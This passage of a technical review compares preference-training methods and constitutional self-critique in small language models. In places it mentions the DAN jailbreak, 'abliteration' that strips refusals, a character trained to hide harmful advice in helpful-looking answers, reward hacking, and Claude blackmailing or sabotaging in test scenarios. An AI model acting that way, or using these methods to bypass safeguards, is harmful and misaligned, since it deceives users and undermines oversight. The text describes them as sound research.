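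PPO trails GRPO, REINFORCE and DPO by about 10 points or more on both tasks. With 200 prompts per comparison, 10 points is about twice the sampling error, which would be only moderately convincing if the gap appeared on just one task. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always wrote the better summary would win only about 70% of comparisons, so the real differences may be larger than the measured ones. If the judge has consistent preferences, such as for a certain style, the ranking partly reflects them.

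Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during DPO training in this benchmark. This takes more compute than offline DPO because it requires generating and scoring answers, as GRPO does. The DPO loss worked well with these fresh answers, but that is not evidence that DPO on a fixed dataset beats PPO. The equal budget may also have put PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO has more settings to tune than the three in the search.

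The best learning rate for DPO was 0.0000001 on every task, the lowest value tested and a tenth of the rate in OXRL. This adds to the case for tuning each method, but it doesn't prove that the rate in OXRL was too high, because the models and tasks differ.

IPO matched DPO on summaries but was barely better than SFT in chat, so its performance depended heavily on the task. Some runs also collapsed into repetition while receiving high rewards, and one model answered a prompt by repeating a fragment of a word. Spangher and colleagues found training with a reward model harder when both the reward model and the policy were small, as they usually are when a developer's hardware has little memory.

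The paper describes one of its rewards as in the style of constitutional AI. That reward measures word overlap with a reference summary and applies a penalty for length. No model judges answers by written principles, so the benchmark doesn't test constitutional training.

### What the choice of algorithm is worth

For tasks with checkable answers, the size of the starting model matters more than the algorithm. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.8% on GSM8K before further training, compared with 58.0% for the best 1.5-billion-parameter model after training. A developer whose device can run the larger model should start with it. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT on good worked solutions is the sensible first attempt, since SGRPO scored 3.6 points higher but took about 12 times as many GPU-hours.

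For training on human preferences, online methods such as GRPO may be worth the extra resources they need if the developer has a good reward model. Among offline losses, no experiment here shows a dependable advantage over DPO, so memory use and the form of the data are better reasons to choose one.

The compute saved by choosing an offline method is probably best used for tuning. By Li's timings, one SGRPO run at 1.5 billion parameters takes as much compute time as eight DPO runs, which is enough to try each of four learning rates with two values of $\beta$. The developer should compare the results on the intended task rather than by validation loss, and repeat the best setting with another seed.

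## Constitutional training and self-critique in models of 4 to 9 billion parameters

The comparisons of DPO, GRPO and PPO did not include constitutional training, so the evidence about it comes from separate projects, each with its own data and baseline. These projects help show whether a small model can write and judge its own training data or needs a larger model for part of that work.

### Model size in Anthropic's 2022 experiments

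Anthropic developed constitutional training on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found the critique step useful mainly for their smaller models, so skipping it to save computation is riskiest with a small model. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms of its own answers, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. A critique may help simply because it puts words about harm into the context before the rewrite.

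The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the gains from later revisions were hard to notice by reading. Reward model scores for harmlessness kept rising with each revision, while scores for helpfulness fell. A developer with little compute can probably stop after one revision.

Model size had a clearer effect on judging answers than on revising them. The Anthropic team wrote 438 pairs of answers, about half of them deliberately difficult, and asked models of different sizes to pick the better answer in each pair. Accuracy rose with size, and reasoning step by step before choosing helped the larger models most. The team expected from this trend that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The findings for each size don't carry over directly to current models, because a 7-billion-parameter model released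 today has usually trained on far more text than one from 2022.

In comparisons, crowdworkers judged the model trained only on revisions less harmful than one trained by RLHF purely for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the AI-feedback stage made the constitutional model the most harmless of all. The test favoured it somewhat, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation over an evasion when both were equally harmless, whereas the human-label model had learned from annotators who rewarded evasive answers.

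Two details of the original recipe matter for the replications. The revision stage mixed about 731,000 revised answers with about 271,000 ordinary helpful ones. In the preference stage, using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked much better than forcing each label to 0 or 1.

### Zhang's replication on Llama 3-8B

Zhang first trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, using a set of answers written by GPT-4 called Alpaca-GPT4. The model then critiqued and revised its answers to Anthropic's collection of questions meant to provoke harmful replies. Zhang used 10,000 of these revisions for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

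For the preference stage, the new model generated two answers to each provocative question, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one under a stated principle. GPT-4o gave no clear choice for about 3% of the pairs, usually because the answers were too similar. Zhang dropped those pairs and ran DPO on 5,000 of the rest.

The share of HEx-PHI requests that obtained a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of 40.8%. The abstract mistakenly reports the 40.8% as a result on MT-Bench, which doesn't test harm. HEx-PHI contains about 300 requests, so the drop is far larger than sampling error. But the model still answered two in five plainly worded harmful requests, which would be a poor result for a public assistant.

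MT-Bench measures helpfulness with 80 two-turn conversations, and a strong model grades each answer from 1 to 10. The average fell from 6.05 to 5.46, but the loss was very uneven:

| MT-Bench score | Before constitutional training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Follow-up answer | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Zhang attributes the fall to the model refusing toxic questions. That doesn't fit the test well, because MT-Bench questions cover topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, where there is little to refuse. It also doesn't explain why scores fell almost five times as much for follow-up answers as for first answers. The training examples paired one question with one answer, so the model may have got worse at continuing a conversation.

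The lack of helpful examples is another likely cause, since Zhang describes no mixture like Anthropic's. The experiment also has no scores between SFT and DPO, so it can't show which stage reduced the harm and which damaged the model.

### Emojis, repetition and "model collapse"

Some of the final model's answers didn't stop when they were complete. The model went on to thank the user, wish them a great day with a smiley, and offer further help, and then repeated much the same lines.

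Zhang traced this to the revisions used for SFT. Many contained rows of repeated emojis, and the model seems to have learned to repeat things at the end of an answer, including whole sentences. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by removing the emojis and training again. Another possible cause is an error in the training code that hides the end-of-answer marker, which often makes models run on like this because they never learn to stop. Zhang doesn't report checking for that error or say how often the repetition occurred.

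The problem Zhang calls "model collapse" looks more like a failure to clean a dataset. The term describes models that degenerate when trained repeatedly on generated text, but this model had only one round of SFT on its own text, and the suspected cause was visible in the data before training. The distinction matters because a developer can fix dirty data with a short program, whereas the method would be ruled out if small models were generally unable to learn from their own output.

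Zhang draws the stronger conclusion that self-improvement is "an emergent property", meaning one that appears only in models above a certain size. Testing this would have required putting a larger model through the same pipeline, with the same 10,000 prompts and no cleaning. The comparison with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model isn't an adequate test, because that model was trained on roughly 70 times as many revisions, with helpful answers mixed in and PPO in place of DPO. Repetition also occurred in Anthropic's work, where Bai and colleagues report that overtrained models attached stock phrases such as "you are valued" to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

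Without a human-label baseline, it is also unclear whether the constitution caused Llama 3-8B's half-point loss on MT-Bench. If DPO on 5,000 human-labelled pairs had produced the same loss, the cause would be safety training in general rather than the constitution. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the Llama result as showing that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

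### A 7-billion-parameter model that did not collapse

An earlier replication on a smaller model is the best reason to doubt the claim. In *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), Hugging Face used Mistral 7B Instruct to write answers, critiques and revisions for about 42,600 of the same kind of provocative prompts. It then trained the base Mistral 7B, which had no instruction tuning, using half of the results for SFT and half for DPO.

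The DPO pairs needed no judge because the revised answer was always the winner and the first answer the loser. This adds no compute beyond the generation the pipeline already does, but it assumes that every revision is an improvement. The company found that the model sometimes failed to detect harm in its own answers. When that happens, the pair may carry almost no information about safety.

During SFT, the team mixed the revisions with UltraChat, a large set of helpful conversations. The MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 to about 6.38 when they added 15% of the revisions, and kept rising as they added more. (The post gives that 15% as 32,000 examples, but 15% of 21,300 is about 3,200.) Scores after DPO varied more, but there was no clear loss of helpfulness.

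A gain of 0.13 on 80 conversations is too small to show that constitutional data makes a model more helpful. Hugging Face suspects that its model inherited some skill from the instruction-tuned Mistral that wrote the revisions. But the result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can write the revisions without the half-point loss that Zhang saw. The most obvious difference between the two projects is the helpful data, but they also prepared their data differently. Hugging Face found that revisions often opened with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and added worked examples to the prompts to stop this. The team considers it necessary to use such examples, write the system prompt carefully or clean the output, especially with small models.

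The safety evidence is much more limited, since it comes from ten prompts held out of the training data. The table gives the number of prompts on which each model avoided undesirable content. "DAN" is a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to act as an assistant without rules.

| Model | Plain request | With DAN | With DAN and a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
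| Constitutional SFT only | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Constitutional SFT and DPO | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With ten prompts, a difference of 10 to 5 would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so constitutional training probably helped on plain requests. DPO, the second half of the work, did not change these counts, but a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

The model card for Hugging Face's *mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai* lists eight devices and a batch size of 256 for SFT. According to Hugging Face's model card for *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, the model ranked the preferred answer first in 67% of evaluation pairs after DPO. Its implied reward was negative for both preferred and rejected answers, so DPO had made both less likely than they were under the reference model, with a larger drop for the rejected ones.

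### Self-critique without any training

A developer can also skip training and have the model criticise and rewrite each of its answers before the user sees it. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested this on four models: Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that learned step-by-step reasoning from outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

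All four models had already learned to refuse some harmful requests, which would have hidden the effect of the critique, so the researchers disabled refusals by "abliteration", which finds a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing and removes it. Each model then answered 90 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories. The researchers next asked the model to critique its own answer for harm, and then to rewrite the answer based on that critique.

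The two Llama-based models improved most. R1-Llama's revised answers contained no harm in several categories, although zero harmful answers out of 15 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques recommended changes that would have made a harmful answer more useful to the person asking. When Llama 3.1 failed, it often recognised the problem but added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

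The models were prepared by abliteration, which affected them unequally, so the results may not mean that Llama models are better critics. Abliteration lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while Llama 3.1's fell by less than a point. After abliteration, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. An ordinary Qwen or Gemma may therefore be a considerably better critic than this experiment suggests.

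The damaged models retained some knowledge of harm. On multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, Qwen2.5 still scored 82.1% after abliteration, while R1-Llama, the better self-critic, scored 77.4%. Developers therefore can't infer from a good score on a multiple-choice safety test that a model will notice harm in an open-ended critique, and would do better to read a few dozen critiques.

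Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that reasoning made R1-Llama more reliable than Llama 3.1. Their evidence includes a lower standard deviation in harm reduction, 31.6 points against 49.0. But the standard deviation of a mostly yes-or-no outcome shrinks automatically as the success rate approaches 100%. The two models also differ in more than reasoning, because DeepSeek built R1-Llama from the base version of Llama 3.1, without Meta's instruction tuning.

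The test can't isolate the effect of the critique either. The prompt for the final rewrite told the model to refuse politely if the question itself was harmful, so a model could write a useless critique and still end with a safe answer. A comparison with that instruction alone would show whether the critique adds anything, and would need only a third of the generation. Because all 90 requests were harmful, the experiment also doesn't measure how often self-critique spoils a good answer. Earlier versions of the prompts did flag harmless answers, so the researchers added "if necessary" to the instruction about refusing.

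### Critique on an 8 GB laptop

Self-critique needs no training hardware, but each answer takes three generations: a draft, a critique and a revision. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) timed the process with a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B on a gaming laptop with an 8 GB graphics card. Four cycles of critique and revision took an average of 70.8 seconds per prompt, and a single cycle took 32.3 seconds.

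If the 32.3 seconds cover the draft, critique and revision, and these are about equally long, a plain answer would take around 11 seconds. The delay feels longer than that ratio suggests because a plain answer appears word by word from the start, while with self-critique the user sees nothing until the revision begins after about 20 seconds. A reasoning model such as R1-Llama would take even longer because it also writes out its reasoning.

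Training moves this work to the developer, who does it once. Zhang's two stages take about $220{,}000\,NT$ operations by the counts in the worked example, excluding GPT-4o and assuming a single pass over the data. Critique at the time of use adds two generated texts, or $4NT$ operations, to every answer. Training therefore takes less computation overall after about 55,000 answers. A public service may reach that number in a day, but one person who asks 50 questions a day would need three years. For a private assistant on a laptop, the stronger argument for training is that the user doesn't have to wait for the two extra texts.

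The single cycle in *Statutory AI* used a different kind of constitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model, first sorted each request into one of five themes, such as fraud or violence. The model under test then criticised its draft according to the articles of the French penal code on that theme. The four-cycle version drew general principles at random, as in the original method. The researchers ran both versions on three models with 1,000 requests designed to get past refusals, and GPT-5 counted the harmful answers:

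| Model | Draft | Four cycles, general principles | One cycle, penal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, 8-bit | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

With general principles, Mistral 7B removed 63% of its harmful answers, while the larger models removed 74 to 77%. With the penal code, it removed 73% and they removed 91 to 94%. The small model could criticise and repair its answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models below a certain size lack this ability, but it left far more harmful answers uncorrected. Some of the difference may not be due to size, because Mistral 7B is an older model from another developer and ran at lower precision.

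It is less clear that the law itself helped. The revision instruction in the penal-code version ruled out anything that could encourage harm "even in a fictional or creative context". Requests written to get past refusals often use a fictional setting, so this wording may explain much of the effect. The setup also favoured the penal code by leaving out every request that Gemini couldn't assign to one of the five themes. Delage and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no articles to apply to harms outside those themes.

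The study has no independent evidence on usefulness. The judges gave each method a "comparison score" that was supposed to take usefulness into account, but for every model that score and the rate of harmful answers add up to exactly 100%. A model that politely refused everything might have scored just as well. The results also depended on the judge. After the penal-code revision, Gemini classified 30.3% of Mistral's answers as still harmful, while GPT-5 classified 21.8% that way.

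### Teaching a character to models of 4 to 8 billion parameters

*Open Character Training* provides the largest body of self-written training text for models of this size. Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 characters, with GLM 4.5 Air as the teacher for DPO. Each small model then wrote 12,000 texts for its own SFT. Of these, 10,000 were reflections in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 were ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The researchers found that the conversations were much more varied than the reflections and reduced the severity of model collapse, the danger that worried Zhang.

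To test how reliably the models stayed in character, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise which of the 11 characters an answer came from. They then added an instruction, worded in eight ways, to 500 prompts, telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. On average, the fully trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given only a system prompt or models whose activations the researchers altered during generation.

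Another test placed an ordinary answer from the untrained model at the start of a conversation and prompted the trained model to "tell me more". The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when the classifier misses a character or detects one that isn't there.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the teacher's answers | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| The same, then SFT on self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

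All three models improved after training on their own text, including the one with 4 billion parameters. This is the clearest evidence against a general rule that small models can't learn from what they write. The result doesn't show that self-written text is better than other text, since no model received the same amount of extra text from the teacher. The task is also easier than revising harmful answers. A model that has already learned to be sarcastic only has to produce more sarcasm, whereas a revision is useful only if the model finds and fixes a fault in its answer.

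Character training had larger side effects than the paper's summary suggests. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses on general tests only for a deliberately malicious character, but in their results Qwen 2.5 also lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with both of the benevolent characters they measured. The standard errors are only about 1.2 points. Qwen's score on WinoGrande rose by more than 10 points with the same characters. Llama 3.1 lost between 1 and 3 points on all five tests with the character devoted to human flourishing. A developer would want to rerun such tests after training even a benevolent character.

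The same pipeline can also train harmful behavior. With the malicious character, it turned all three models into assistants that hide harmful advice in answers that look helpful.

### Self-judging and larger judges

None of these experiments compares a small model's own judgments with a larger model's while keeping everything else the same. The available evidence suggests that how the two compare depends on the task.

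*Critique of reasoning.* In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models to judge whether answers to mathematics, programming and factual questions were correct. Only the large models did noticeably better than guessing, and models had particular difficulty judging their own answers. Harm is probably easier to detect than a wrong calculation, because the request often reveals it. The results are also from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how large a model must be to do this now.

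*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on AI feedback performs about as well as training on human feedback for summaries and for helpful, harmless dialogue. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, model judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. The last bias matters less when a small model judges two of its own answers, because it wrote both, but the other two remain. Asking for each judgment twice, with the answers in opposite order, exposes the position bias but doubles the number of judgments.

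Small models can be good labellers when the rule is precise. The same paper describes labellers, built on small models, that check answers against rules written in a formal logic and detect violations at least as well as the largest models do. A rule like "never give a dose without a warning" suits this approach better than "be wise and ethical".

The case for using a larger model is strongest at the revision step. In the Llama replication, GPT-4o did the judging, but the suspected source of the repetition was the revisions, which the small model had written without supervision. Zhang proposes having a more capable model check or clean the revisions before SFT.

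Recent work at Anthropic also suggests that the rewriting step matters, though the models' sizes are undisclosed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in invented scenarios that tempted it to do so. They trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The model misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios after training on the rewritten advice and 19% after training on the original drafts, compared with 22% without such training.

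The researchers ran most of their experiments on "Sonnet-class and Haiku-class" models, without giving parameter counts, and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. A 7-billion-parameter model might gain much less from rewriting its own advice, because rewriting helps only if the second version is better. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Explaining those reasons well is harder than writing a refusal, which is another argument for having a capable model write the examples.

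Anthropic's constitution has also grown longer. The 2022 version listed short principles, while *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for its models in detail. Other developers have taken their principles from public sources, such as the Swiss constitutional values used for Apertus. A long document is awkward for a small model, which has to reread the relevant text for every critique. Kutasov and colleagues split their constitution into sections and used only the relevant one, which would work for models of any size.

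Using a larger model run by another company is cheap for a dataset of this size. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI ranking as much cheaper than human feedback, and a rough calculation supports this. Labelling 6,000 pairs of 500-token answers means reading about 7 million tokens, which costs less than $20 at $2.50 per million. Having the larger model write 10,000 critiques and revisions would take about 15 million tokens of input and 10 million of output. If output costs $10 per million, the total is about $140, the price of roughly 47 hours of H100 time at the $3 hourly rate in Li's experiments. These estimates don't apply to a developer who can't send data to an outside company, who would need a machine that can run the larger model.

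When a small model writes its own revisions, structured prompts make the results easier to check. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses one prompt to request a critique in a fixed format, with a rationale and a short list of required changes, and a second to request a short revision that follows only that critique and doesn't mention the first answer. The researchers used the revisions for one epoch of SFT on a Mistral model, with a batch size of one per device. A simple program can discard critiques that break the format and revisions that end in a row of emojis.

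## DPO and PPO on responses missing from the preference data

A preference dataset usually holds only two of the many answers the policy could write to each prompt, but training changes the probability of all of them. The DPO loss includes only those two, so any change to the others is a side effect, whereas PPO samples answers from the policy throughout training. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) argued that this difference gives DPO a fundamental weakness. The paper's proof shows less than it seems to, but its experiments found a real problem, which several later methods try to fix.

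### Every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss

The proof starts from the derivation of DPO, in which a policy's DPO loss is the reward-model loss of its implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

Suppose a reward model has reached the lowest possible loss on the preference pairs, and PPO has found the best policy for it. That policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so its implied reward is the reward model's score plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within each pair. The policy therefore also minimises the DPO loss, even if it performs badly because it exploits errors in the reward model.

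Xu and colleagues use an example to show that the reverse is false. It has three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives answers 1 and 2 the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

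$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

The DPO loss is 0.69 when $a=b$ and falls to zero as $b$ does, whatever the value of $a$. When $b=0$, a policy that gives answer 3 a probability of 0.9 therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the preferred answer. PPO can't reach the first policy, because its solution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and answer 3's reference probability is zero.

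### The counterexample needs a probability of exactly zero

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so no answer has a reference probability of exactly zero. If answer 3 has a reference probability of one in a million instead, the difference between the methods disappears. The reward-model loss depends only on the gap between the scores of answers 1 and 2, so a perfectly fitted reward model can give answer 3 any score, and one of those scores makes the bad policy optimal for PPO too. The same is true of any policy that minimises the DPO loss. Its implied reward fits the data as well as any reward can, and running PPO on that reward returns the same policy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DPO has more bad solutions than PPO for a real language model.

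The theorem also assumes that the policy can take any form and that both methods train to the exact optimum. It describes which policies minimise the loss, while a developer cares about which one training finds. DPO starts from the reference model, so if each of the three answers had its own adjustable score, training would raise answer 1's score, lower answer 2's and leave answer 3's at zero, which leads to the same policy as PPO.

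Probability can still move to an unseen answer in a less artificial case. Suppose the reference model gives the winner 10%, the loser 50% and a third answer 40%. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by equal amounts. When the two become equally likely, each has about 26%, and the third answer has risen to 47% although it appears in no preference pair. If each answer had its own separate score, further training would eventually bring the third answer back down. In a language model all answers share the same weights, so this isn't guaranteed. Hugging Face's constitutional version of Mistral 7B seems to be a real example, because DPO made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely on average, and the lost probability must have gone to other text.

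PPO has a practical advantage over DPO on answers missing from the preference data. When the policy starts to write such an answer, it appears in the rollouts, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty counts against it. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks that chose among eight answers to each of eight prompts. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

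### Over-optimisation under both methods

The KL penalty limits the damage from a reward model's errors but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of 0.5 and a bad one 0.001, and the reward model wrongly scores the bad one 0.7 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer over the good one by $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, so the bad answer gets 69% of their combined probability. With $\beta=0.5$ it gets less than 1%, but the stronger penalty also limits how far the policy shifts toward answers the reward model correctly prefers.

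Reward over-optimisation occurs when training goes on so long that the answers get worse even as the score it optimises keeps improving. DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 billion parameters and more with DPO and had a larger model compare their answers with those of the starting model. The trained models' win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, so a developer has to generate and compare answers to know when to stop.

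### PPO's lead in the 2024 experiments

In their main safety experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. When both answers were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a model released with the dataset, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
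|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, leaving out pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also leaving out pairs with two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly sampled answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Better preparation and data raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points, which left PPO only about 4 points ahead. The model also became less helpful, which is unsurprising because its training data no longer included pairs with two safe answers, the only ones labelled for helpfulness. No version of DPO matched PPO on both safety and helpfulness, which is the paper's best evidence for PPO.

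The gap was smaller in ordinary chat. On HH-RLHF, again with Llama-2-7B and with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answer won 42% of comparisons and DPO's won 30%, with the rest tied. Against DPO trained on newly sampled answers, PPO won 36% to 28%. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, from the same year, also found that preference data mattered most. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

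DPO and PPO differed most on programming, but mainly in models too large for a developer with little hardware. The figures below are the share of introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, that each model solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama | SFT | DPO on new answers | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

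At 7 billion parameters, PPO did slightly worse than the SFT model it started from, including on the harder problems, although the abstract claims that PPO surpasses other alignment methods "in all cases". On CodeContest, a more difficult benchmark, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after SFT and none after DPO, which had reduced its output to meaningless fragments of code.

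These programming results probably overstate PPO's advantage for preference training. The reward came from running each program on test cases, so there was no reward model to exploit. The version of DPO with new answers was also at a disadvantage on APPS. When the model generated no correct program, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, which reintroduced text that the policy might never write.

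PPO also needed careful tuning. With batches of 64 answers, it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. The last change fits poorly with the theory, because a moving reference model no longer limits how far the policy can move in total from its starting point. In chat, the three changes together raised the average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so they seem much less important there. DPO's average reward was 0.611.

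These results don't settle how DPO and PPO compare on smaller models. In Spangher and colleagues' experiments with 2-billion-parameter policies, DPO on fresh answers beat PPO by about 10 points.

### Sampling new answers during DPO

The most direct fix is to add the missing answers to the data. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. If the policy has drifted towards a strange answer, that answer can now appear in the data as a rejected answer. But if the reward model overrates it, it can appear as the preferred one, so this method is vulnerable to the same kind of reward model errors that PPO can exploit.

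If a reward model replaces the judge, each pair takes as much computation as in AI feedback with DPO, $20NT+4MT$. The developer can unload the reward model before DPO starts, as in the single-round method of Khaki and colleagues, so peak memory stays at DPO's level if the reward model fits on the GPU by itself.

### DPO-PRO and uncertain labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address a different weakness, the unreliability of the labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a probability $q$ that the first answer is better, rather than a simple choice. During training it replaces $q$ with the least favourable value within a set range:

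$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

The sign is the one that opposes the policy's current preference, the result stays between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ sets the size of the range. With $\rho=0.1$, if the policy already favours the first answer, a label of 70% becomes about 56%, while a label of 99% becomes 96%, so the policy learns less from doubtful pairs. This worst case is exact and takes almost no extra computation, but it covers only the labels, so it places no limit on the third answer in the counterexample. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, the method is identical to DPO.

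Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a model of 3.8 billion parameters, on one 40 GB A100. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers from several models, and mixed each label with its opposite. These are the win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, according to a reward model:

| Weight on the opposite label | DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
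| 0 | 29.8% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 0.3 | 28.2% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 0.6 | 21.8% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

The paper reports that DPO-PRO beats the alternatives at every noise level on this kind of measure, but DPO was ahead at 0.3. The result at 0.6 is also hard to attribute to better learning. When the noise weight is above 0.5, the labels favour the worse answer on average, so any method that learns less from them will do less harm.

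In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote scoring rules for choosing which mothers a health programme should telephone. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons with clean labels and 63.9% with noisy ones. Label noise shouldn't help that much, so the test is probably too erratic to rank the methods.

The extra compute goes into producing the labels. For the health task, Kim and colleagues had a model judge each pair ten times. A reward model can supply $q$ with less compute, since its scores convert directly into a probability.

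### PEPO and agreement between several policies

PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, deals with unseen answers more directly. It splits the preference data into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate set of LoRA matrices on each, with a slightly modified DPO loss. To answer a prompt, it uses the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives to an answer:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

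Suppose one policy has ended up with the bad solution from the counterexample, (0.1, 0, 0.9), and another has (0.99, 0, 0.01). Taking the minimum for each response gives (0.1, 0, 0.01), which rescales to 91% for the good answer and 9% for the unseen one. The full formula also corrects for each policy's general drift on the prompt. The method fails if all the policies make the same mistake, which is a real possibility because they share a starting model.

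The guarantee depends on how well the data covers a good policy $\pi^*$. Averaged over prompts, the measure is

$$C^*=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that the dataset's answers came from. In the three-answer example it is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so $C^*$ is 2 for the policy that always gives answer 1 and infinite for any policy that uses answer 3. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst such value over all policies, which makes them empty here. PEPO's depends only on the 2.

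This theorem handles missing answers better than the one comparing DPO with PPO, but it holds only for finite sets of prompts and answers, and the data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. It also requires an impractical number of policies, $L$. For one prompt, three answers and 95% confidence, the formula gives $L=19$, whereas the experiments used two to four.

PEPO still worked in practice on Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where its win rate rose and then levelled off at the point where DPO's fell. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting Llama model and 87.2% with the starting Mistral model. The better of two other methods designed to limit over-optimisation won 70.7% and 82.8%.

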